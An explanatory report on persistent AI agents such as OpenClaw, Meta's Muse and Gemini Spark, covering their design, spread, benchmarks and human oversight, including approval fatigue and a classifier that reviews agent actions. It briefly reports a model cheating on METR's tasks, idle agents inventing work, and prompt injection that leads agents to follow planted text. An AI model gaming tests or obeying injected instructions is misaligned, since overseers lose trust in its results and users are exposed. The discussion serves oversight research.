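# Governing persistent autonomous AI agents: how they are deployed and how far rules keep up

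## What is a persistent AI agent, and how is one launched and kept running?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. It is built around a large language model, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. When the model's output contains a request to open a web page or send an email, the harness carries out the request, gives the model the result and runs it again.

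A persistent agent keeps its memory and goals between sessions and acts on a schedule or trigger, without a new human prompt. Its owner can give it a job on Monday and leave it to work unattended until Friday. Gizmodo's article *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark, a Personal AI Agent* credited OpenClaw with starting the craze for such personal agents. OpenClaw is a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. Google announced its competitor, Gemini Spark, in May 2026, and Meta followed with Muse in September.

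### What persistence adds

Unlike a chatbot that forgets each conversation, a persistent agent carries notes from one day's work into the next, so mistaken or malicious details survive along with useful ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents memory as a selling point, saying that Muse can act on something a person mentioned only once and can recall their friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

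Because the agent acts on a schedule, it often works when nobody is watching. To do anything useful then, it needs standing credentials: passwords, login cookies and access keys that a person hands over once and that stay valid until someone revokes them. Some products also let the agent spend money. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card to hide the buyer's real card details.

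Developers, deployers and third parties all have a stake in such an agent. A developer builds the model, the harness or the finished product, and one agent may have several developers. For example, an OpenClaw agent can combine OpenClaw's harness, a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and add-ons by people the other developers don't know. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it access and goals. Third parties are everyone else the agent's actions affect, such as the recipient of its emails or the seller it negotiates with. Another is the dinner guest whose allergies are stored in Muse's memory, who never agreed to be involved and may not know that Muse exists.

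### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ a good deal in how much they leave to people. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort them into five levels by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same model, tools and request, varying only the user's involvement. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

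| Level | User's role | What the example agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms once the user opens a browser, and summarises a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits, then reads the literature while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the project itself, and asks the user which areas to explore more deeply |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen or needs a yes to the report's format |
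| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report; the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The agent is the same in every row of the example, which illustrates the paper's main argument that autonomy is the developer's decision and does not simply rise with capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through sums all day without supervision. If they are right, a rule-maker can require less autonomy without requiring a weaker model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and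 cites the SAE levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale.

Persistent agents are hard to place on this scale. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, but on a scheduled run a timer issues it, using wording that someone may have written weeks earlier. An agent can also move between levels within a day. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, which is level 4 behaviour, but it carries out the steps in between without asking. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval, which resembles level 5, but its deployer can redirect it with a chat message, which level 5 does not allow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, likewise counts most agents as less than fully autonomous.

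### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a good example because its code and documentation are public. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation maintains it, and anyone may run it for free. The deployer chooses which company's language model the agent uses, and talks to the agent through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp.

The gateway is the part that runs all the time. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it holds the connections to messaging apps, the configuration, the credentials and the interface other programs use to control the agent. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

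An incoming message starts the model loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness first takes in the message and assembles the context (all the text the model will see), then runs the model, executes the tools the model calls, streams the reply and saves the result. Each session has only one run at a time, which keeps its records consistent.

The agent's character and standing instructions are stored in plain text files that the deployer can edit. SOUL.md sets out its persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, including how to use its memory. The harness loads both files at the start of every session, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Memory is also stored as text. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes a folder of dated daily notes and a separate file, MEMORY.md, of long-term memories distilled from them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*,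 written by a research group that runs its own OpenClaw agents, describes these files as a scaffold that gives a model identity, memory and capabilities without hard-coding any of them. Anyone who can edit the files can therefore change the agent. The folder that holds them is also the agent's working directory, so the agent's own tools can reach them.

A skill is a package of instructions, often written by a third party, that an agent can follow to do a particular kind of task. OpenClaw has a public registry of skills, ClawHub, which displays security scan results. ClawHub can let a deployer install a skill while its scan is still pending, but it shows a warning.

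The agent is persistent because it has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals so that it can decide whether to act.

### One wake cycle

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* guide gives enough detail to follow a single wake from start to finish. Suppose the deployer has put two of the guide's sample tasks in a checklist file named HEARTBEAT.md: look for urgent unread email every 30 minutes, and scan the calendar every two hours. Both tasks last ran at 10:00, and it is now 10:30.

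1. The timer fires. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Unless the deployer sets active hours, the timer runs all day and all night.
2. OpenClaw checks whether the wake is worth a call to the model. It skips or postpones the run if other work is under way, if the checklist is empty or if no task is due. Only the email check is due at 10:30, so the calendar task stays out of the prompt.
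3. OpenClaw sends the model a prompt in the place where a person's message would normally go. The standard wording orders the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly and not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". The instruction files go along with it and so, unless the deployer has chosen a fresh session for each wake, does the conversation so far.
4. The model responds with a tool call, here a request to read the inbox. The harness executes the call and returns the emails as text. The model then calls another tool or writes its reply. A run that reaches ten minutes stops, unless the deployer has set a different limit.
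5. The harness sorts the reply. A model that has found nothing urgent returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discards. Any other reply is an alert, and the harness passes it to the chat channel that the deployer selected.
6. OpenClaw records the time at which the email task last ran, and the session transcript can keep the exchange for later audit, although the ordinary chat view hides the prompt. Whatever the agent wrote into its notes stays on disk. At 11:00 the timer fires again, and the agent picks up from those notes.

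The second step is ordinary code and costs nothing, but the fourth is expensive. Companies bill by the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read text. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's guide, a wake with full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a wake in a fresh session. At the default interval, the agent wakes 48 times a day.

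The chat channel in step five is set to "none" by default, so a new deployer's agent can wake, use its tools and finish without messaging anybody. An empty checklist cancels the wake, but if the checklist file does not exist, the wake goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The deployer can also ask the agent to keep the checklist up to date, in which case the agent writes instructions that it will later follow.

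Other harnesses work similarly. Hermes Agent, OpenClaw's closest rival, also has a timer. Its prompt instructs the agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. The makers of both programs evidently found that an idle agent tends to invent work unless instructed otherwise.

### Launching an agent and setting its reach

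A deployer first needs a computer that stays on. The documentation menu of OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* links to installation guides for a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, and for rented servers from more than a dozen companies. A setup command then creates the configuration file and the starter set of text files, according to OpenClaw's workspace guide. The deployer connects a model and a messaging app, edits SOUL.md, installs any skills and leaves the heartbeat on. Some preparation can make launching faster. Bau Lab, for example, starts each of its agents on a rented server with a single command.

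While setting up an agent, the deployer makes choices that affect other people, and the most important is which accounts the agent can use. An agent can do more harm with the deployer's main email account than with a new one of its own, because the main account lets it read years of correspondence, receive password-reset links for other services and write to anyone under the deployer's name.

Permissions determine which tools the agent has and whether a person must approve their use. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's machine without asking anyone for approval.

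How much damage a bad command can do depends on how isolated the agent is. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps a program from touching the rest of the machine. Programs in OpenClaw's standard sandbox, which is off by default, have no network connection, cannot alter the system's core files and run without administrator rights.

These defaults suit one trusted person using one assistant, which is how the developers describe the product. For people who do not trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines. A deployer can tighten any of the settings later, but until then the agent runs every half hour with the access it was given on the first day. A deployer who clicked through the setup may not remember what access they granted.

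### Limits in words and limits in code

A deployer who wants an agent never to email customers can write that instruction in AGENTS.md or give the agent no means of sending email. According to OpenClaw, this is a main difference between agent harnesses, which either enforce a policy in code or have it "requested in the system prompt", the standing text that a harness places before every conversation.

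A model receives written instructions as text, in the same context as emails and web pages by strangers. It usually follows the instructions, but nothing forces it to. Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The agent may then follow a sentence in an email instead of one in AGENTS.md. But an injected instruction can't make the agent use a password it doesn't have or run a tool that the harness blocks. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its engineering work between probabilistic defences, which will sometimes fail, and enforced boundaries, which limit what the agent can do in the first place.

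A small failure rate matters more when an agent runs persistently. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails to follow a given instruction on one run in a thousand, and that runs are independent. An agent that wakes 48 times a day makes 1,440 runs in 30 days, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76%. For a chatbot used once a day, the chance over the same period is about 3%.

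Code can block only what someone has specified in advance. A harness can cap a payment or cut off outgoing mail, but it has no setting for "don't be rude to suppliers" or "keep quiet about anything my sister would consider private", so rules like those can only be given as instructions. Barriers in code can also have gaps. By OpenClaw's own account, its allowlist for outgoing traffic covers only programs that cooperate with it, and native plugins run inside the main process without a sandbox. OpenClaw's argument for enforcement in code is also an argument against Hermes Agent, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's own sandbox being off by default. Even so, code does enforce limits more reliably than instructions. Hermes's own security policy is if anything stricter on this point, since it accepts only the operating system as a security boundary against a hostile model.

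### Self-hosted and hosted agents

With OpenClaw, the deployer makes these decisions. Meta and Google make most of them for the customer, because they run the agents on their own computers.

Each Muse agent has a dedicated virtual machine, a self-contained computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' launch report, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta keeps the customer's data and credentials on that machine, in storage that lets Muse use a password without seeing it. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level, and it must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The design combines a limit enforced by code, which routes all of Muse's traffic through Sentinel, with one that depends on Sentinel's judgement. Meta calls Sentinel an agent too, and if a language model makes its decisions,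 it may approve actions it should block.

Gemini Spark runs on Google's cloud and, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), keeps working when the customer's laptop is closed and phone is locked. It can browse through the customer's own copy of Chrome or a remote browser run by Google. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* divides the product into tasks (what to do), schedules (when) and skills (how), with at most 15 tasks under way at a time. A schedule can start a task at a set time or in response to an event. In one example from Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, the agent drafts a reply whenever the customer's manager sends an email containing a job to do, so the manager starts the agent, probably without knowing it.

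Who can stop an agent depends on where it runs. A deployer can shut down a self-hosted agent by ending the process or unplugging the machine. The OpenClaw Foundation cannot shut it down because it offers no hosted service. OpenClaw explains that, by default, an installation contacts the Foundation only to check for a new version, and that the deployer can turn this check off. The Foundation can publish a safer release but cannot make anyone install it. The company behind the language model can refuse further requests, and a server company can switch off a rented machine, but neither can stop an agent that uses an open model on the deployer's home computer.

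Customers of a hosted agent can pause it or turn it off in the settings, though Google warns that a customer who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. The hosting company can also halt one agent or all of them, and it can withhold the product from whole countries. Google does not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. No one can make such a decision about OpenClaw.

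Where an agent's records are kept follows the same division. An OpenClaw agent's transcripts and credentials are stored on the deployer's disk, while the model company receives whatever text passes through its model. Muse shows its customer an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, but the underlying data stays on Meta's servers. Meta lets customers opt out of having their interactions used to train its models, and has promised a version, due before the end of 2026, whose data only the customer can decrypt. Spark's remote browser and remote computer work only if the customer lets Google save their activity. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes activity automatically after 18 months unless the customer changes the setting, but it can keep conversations that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even after the customer deletes the originals.

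Who hosts an agent matters to anyone who later has to find out what it did. An investigator looking into a hosted agent can go to one company that holds every customer's records. If the agent is self-hosted, the best evidence belongs to the deployer, who may be at fault and can erase it. A regulator can write to two companies about hosted agents, but self-hosted agents run on an unknown number of private machines.

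### Law, technical standards and social norms

Laws, technical standards and social norms all apply to these agents. Law binds developers and deployers whether or not they consent, and courts and regulators enforce it. Technical standards are shared specifications that let software from different makers work together or meet a common test. OpenClaw already follows several, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents find and message one another. If a harness ignores a standard like these, the connection fails immediately. Social norms are expectations that people hold each other to, and the penalty for breaking one is a complaint, a loss of reputation or exclusion from a group. Each kind of rule has its own norm lag, the time from when a technology becomes widely used to when rules for it are in force and people follow them.

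A rule can also change from one kind to another. Programmers who collaborate on a change customarily share credit for it, which is only a norm. OpenClaw now extends that credit to eligible people who prompted an agent in a shared session. Code adds their names when OpenClaw's gateway publishes the change, but the names depend on a line in the system prompt when the agent submits it by the ordinary route.

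## How fast have these agents spread?

Persistent agents went from a hobby project to a mass-market product in under a year. Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025, and by 21 October 2026 more than 10 million people had set up accounts with Meta's Muse. The number of people who use such an agent every day is much harder to determine, because most published figures are counts of bookmarks, registrations or sign-ups.

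### From AutoGPT to Muse

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released the forerunner of these agents, AutoGPT, on 30 March 2023. A user gave it a goal and up to five sub-goals, and it split the work into steps and called OpenAI's GPT-4 model for each one. It became the top trending project on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. But it tended to forget what it had already done and repeat the same step endlessly, and the user paid for every repetition.

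OpenClaw appeared almost 32 months later. It used stronger models, stored its memory in files and let people interact with it in messaging apps they already used.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Richards releases AutoGPT |
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes OpenClaw's first version, under the name Warelay |
| 28 January 2026 | Matt Schlicht opens Moltbook, a forum for agents |
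| 30 January 2026 | After a trademark complaint from Anthropic about the name Clawdbot, and three days as Moltbot, the program becomes OpenClaw |
| 14 February 2026 | Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI and a foundation to look after OpenClaw |
| 2 March 2026 | OpenClaw has 247,000 stars on GitHub |
| 10 March 2026 | Meta buys Moltbook |
| May 2026 | Google announces Gemini Spark |
| 30 August 2026 | The OpenClaw Foundation releases OpenClaw 2.0 |
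| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| 21 October 2026 | Meta reports more than 10 million Muse accounts in the United States and Canada |

In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw's security risk to that of a virus. But by May, Microsoft was testing ClawPilot, a desktop program built on OpenClaw, with its own staff. Meta advertised its personal AI agent, Muse, as "always working with your goals" (Combs, 2026, *What is Meta's Muse AI agent?*). The month before, Mark Zuckerberg had promised in an essay that everyone would have an agent working "24/7" on their behalf (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

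OpenClaw was meanwhile becoming easier to install. Early in 2026, one of its maintainers warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who did not know how to use a command line. Version 2.0 simplified installation and changed the browser interface, memory, skills and security, as InfoQ reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

### The businesses and communities around OpenClaw

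The ecosystem that has grown around OpenClaw, which is free, includes the skill registry ClawHub, independent skill directories, setup guides, and companies that install or host agents for other people. Rivals such as NanoClaw advertise tighter isolation from the rest of the machine. OpenClaw's documentation is available in 21 languages.

OpenClaw spread especially fast in China. By March 2026 Tencent and Z.ai had announced services built on it, and Chinese developers had adapted it to work with DeepSeek's models and domestic messaging apps. Investors looked for other companies that might profit from what they called the "lobster trade", after the program's mascot. Several local governments announced support for the industry in the same month that the central government restricted OpenClaw's use in state agencies and banks.

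One offshoot, Moltbook, is a forum where agents post, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to read. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw and came back about every half hour, the heartbeat's default interval. Posts about philosophy, trade unions and private languages for agents spread widely on human social media, but they are weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. Journalists traced many of the best-known posts to people directing their agents, and a *Wired* reporter posted as an agent by copying a few commands. In February the site added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person could pass it by giving it to a chatbot. Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and moved the team into its AI division, Superintelligence Labs.

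### What the numbers count

OpenClaw collected 247,000 GitHub stars in its first 14 weeks. A star is a bookmark that a person can give without installing the program, so the count measures attention, mostly among programmers. By the same date, OpenClaw also had 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code under other people's accounts. Forking takes slightly more commitment than starring, but many forked copies are never run.

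Estimates of OpenClaw's active users are based on download counts, which can mislead in either direction. A company that reinstalls the program on 50 test machines adds 50 downloads, while an agent that has run on one home computer since spring adds only one. The Foundation could make a rough count from the version checks that installations send by default, but it would miss deployers who had turned them off.

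Moltbook's totals show that agents can far outnumber the people who own them. A database that the site left exposed in February listed 1.5 million agents belonging to 17,000 owners, or about 88 each. By 6 June the site reported 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000, or 7%, were "human-verified".

Muse's total is the best consumer figure because it counts people. However, it covers everyone who has set up an account (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so it could include people who tried Muse once and stopped. Meta measures its older apps by average daily users, of whom there are 3.64 billion, and that measure would exclude abandoned accounts. There are some signs that people do use Muse. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, cites Meta's statements that shopping was the most common use and that people frequently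 connected their email and calendars.

The choice of figure also affects when the norm lag starts. For the general public, October 2026 is a safer date for wide use than March, which is based on OpenClaw's burst of stars, because stars are poor evidence of use. Counting from October, lawmakers had had less than two months by early December to respond to consumer agents as a mass product, although they had had a year's warning.

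### Longer tasks, lower costs and free code

Models can now finish much longer jobs than they could in AutoGPT's day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a human expert. A model's horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it would succeed half the time. METR's guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. A model with a 12-hour horizon might take minutes to finish a task that would take a human expert 12 hours.

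From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the prediction was much too conservative.

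Those hour figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR declined to treat any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as reliable, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success.

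METR then added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

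Even a reliable time horizon would need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A persistent agent also has little need of a long horizon if it only sorts email every half hour, though it does need one if its deployer leaves it a week's work.

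Costs have fallen too. In 2023, GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, so 19 cents bought at most about 6,300 tokens, or fewer than 5,000 words. In late 2026, Koc and colleagues estimated that the same 19 cents covered a whole attempt at an everyday task by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in a workspace that typically held 188 files. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.10 an attempt and passed only slightly more often (62.5% of attempts against 61.4%). These estimates use list prices and exclude servers and some retries. For an agent that runs continuously and wakes 48 times a day, a task of this size at each wake would cost about $9 a day with Sol and $53 with Astra.

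The OpenClaw harness is free, and its licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. It also performs about as well as the alternatives tested. Koc and colleagues ran the same 18 models in five harnesses and found average pass rates between 42.2% and 44.7%. OpenClaw scored 43.0%, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, though a smaller open-source harness called Pi scored higher than OpenClaw. A company that wants to launch an agent can start with free software and rent a model.

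### Evidence of slower adoption

Unreliability is the best-documented obstacle. The OpenClaw Foundation published the first ShellBench results on 24 November 2026, and *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that even agents using the leading models failed to complete about four in ten tasks. An enlarged December edition covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. Its 100 tasks come from patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and their files include outdated records, conflicting information and phishing emails. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

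Agents passed 42.9% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had the highest pass rate of any model, averaging 66.4% across the harnesses.

Koc and colleagues also had each agent try every task three times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. Its overall pass rate was 62.5%, so if its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Instead, its failures clustered on particular tasks. It was reliable on about half of them, failed every attempt on a quarter and was inconsistent on the rest. Some of the inconsistent results may be grading errors, because the grader, itself a language model, judged each run only once, as Koc (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*.

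These scores probably make agents look worse than most users would find them. One task asked for a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at. Agents chose the right one in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the files behind the choice. The designers also considered difficulty when choosing tasks, so the pass rate is not an estimate of how often agents succeed in ordinary use.

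Among attempts that got all the work right, 11.2% still broke a safety requirement that would matter to any user, such as keeping private information out of an email. The grader may have been too harsh, as human reviewers upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked. But each attempt was a single job, so the test could not reveal mistakes that build up in an agent's memory over weeks. The test also left out Muse's own harness. Meta's two models averaged 47.4% and 39.7% in the five harnesses it did use.

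There is less evidence on businesses. Small firms and freelancers have used OpenClaw to find and research potential customers, where mistakes do little harm. Tests on more demanding office work have gone less well. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

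Data from inside the AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of research task that models completed with 80% success at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam criticizes the forecasts that others have built on METR's chart, and METR's own measurements could be sound for the tasks it set. But for a business deciding whether to let an agent work on its accounts unsupervised, the companies' experience is more useful than the chart.

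## How closely do people supervise their agents, and can they stop them?

As people get used to an agent, they check fewer of its actions beforehand, and they approve almost all of its permission requests. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code. Researchers know much less about agents that run for weeks, which are harder to watch and to stop.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

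Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so they show when a person stepped in. The researchers also sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. That sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same agent. For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data, so a Claude model classified it, judging, for example, how risky an action was and whether a person took part.

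Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works unattended by timing each turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were also giving existing models more to do. After mid-January it fell somewhat. The number of users doubled around then, and Anthropic suspects that people also returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

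More experienced users were more likely to use full auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking a person to confirm each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from vetting each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

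That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Even these users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, but this figure is best treated as an upper limit because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Only 0.8% of actions (about 8,000 in the sample) looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

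### What coding sessions cannot show

In the Claude Code data, a person starts each turn, and about 99.9% of turns end within roughly 45 minutes. A persistent agent may start running overnight with nobody there to interrupt it. Programmers can also test code and restore an earlier version, but a message sent to a landlord can rarely be tested first or undone.

The API sample contains some persistent agents. One group of calls was routine status monitoring during heartbeat checks, which Claude scored at 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. But Anthropic can't link the calls, so a month's work by one agent appears as thousands of separate actions. The study would therefore miss a harmful plan made of individually harmless steps. It also covers only one company's models and ended before Google and Meta launched their consumer agents.

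*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying persistent agents. It draws on 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own use of OpenClaw between January and April 2026. A language model labelled what each writer cared about and whether they had got it. Writers had got what they wanted in 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 29.4% of those about the work of supervising it. About 13% of all the posts concerned the agent's resource use and cost, while fewer than 3% concerned approvals and other points where a user intervenes.

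Most of the complaints were about having to answer approval requests. One person's agent ran on a machine where the requests never appeared, so they kept a browser window open and authorised each step by hand. Ma and colleagues distinguish these requests from gates, which a user sets once before a run, and from records, which a user reads afterwards. Users were content with gates and records. Reddit posts are a poor sample of OpenClaw's users, and one person may have written many of them, but they suggest that approval requests work badly in a product meant to run unattended.

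### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each permission request as they pile up. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, and a heavy user may face hundreds of requests a day. By the company's count in March 2026, users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

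A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless, and the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 testers for what it told them was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and people may be more attentive in real work.

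Survey results are similar. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved actions this way. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect how many problems they hear of.

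Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests out of habit or under time pressure. Their accounts count against Anthropic's suggestion that the growth of auto-approve reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", and some of that growth may be due to exhaustion.

Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

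### Handing approval to a second model

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews some of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, search and edit the project it is working on without review, since the user can undo those edits. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged.

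The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes tool results so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier. A separate filter scans those results for prompt injection and warns the agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision passes to a person. If no one is available, the program ends.

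In Anthropic's first tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester trial, far more than people did. Anthropic makes and sells the product it was testing, but it also brought in Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the system. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

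In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. All interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A persistent agent needs something like auto mode because its owner is usually absent. But auto mode relies on its classifier to infer what the user would want from what the user has said, and when the agent starts a scheduled run, the latest instruction may be weeks old. A vague instruction in October to "keep my inbox tidy" is weak evidence that the user consents to deleting a folder in December.

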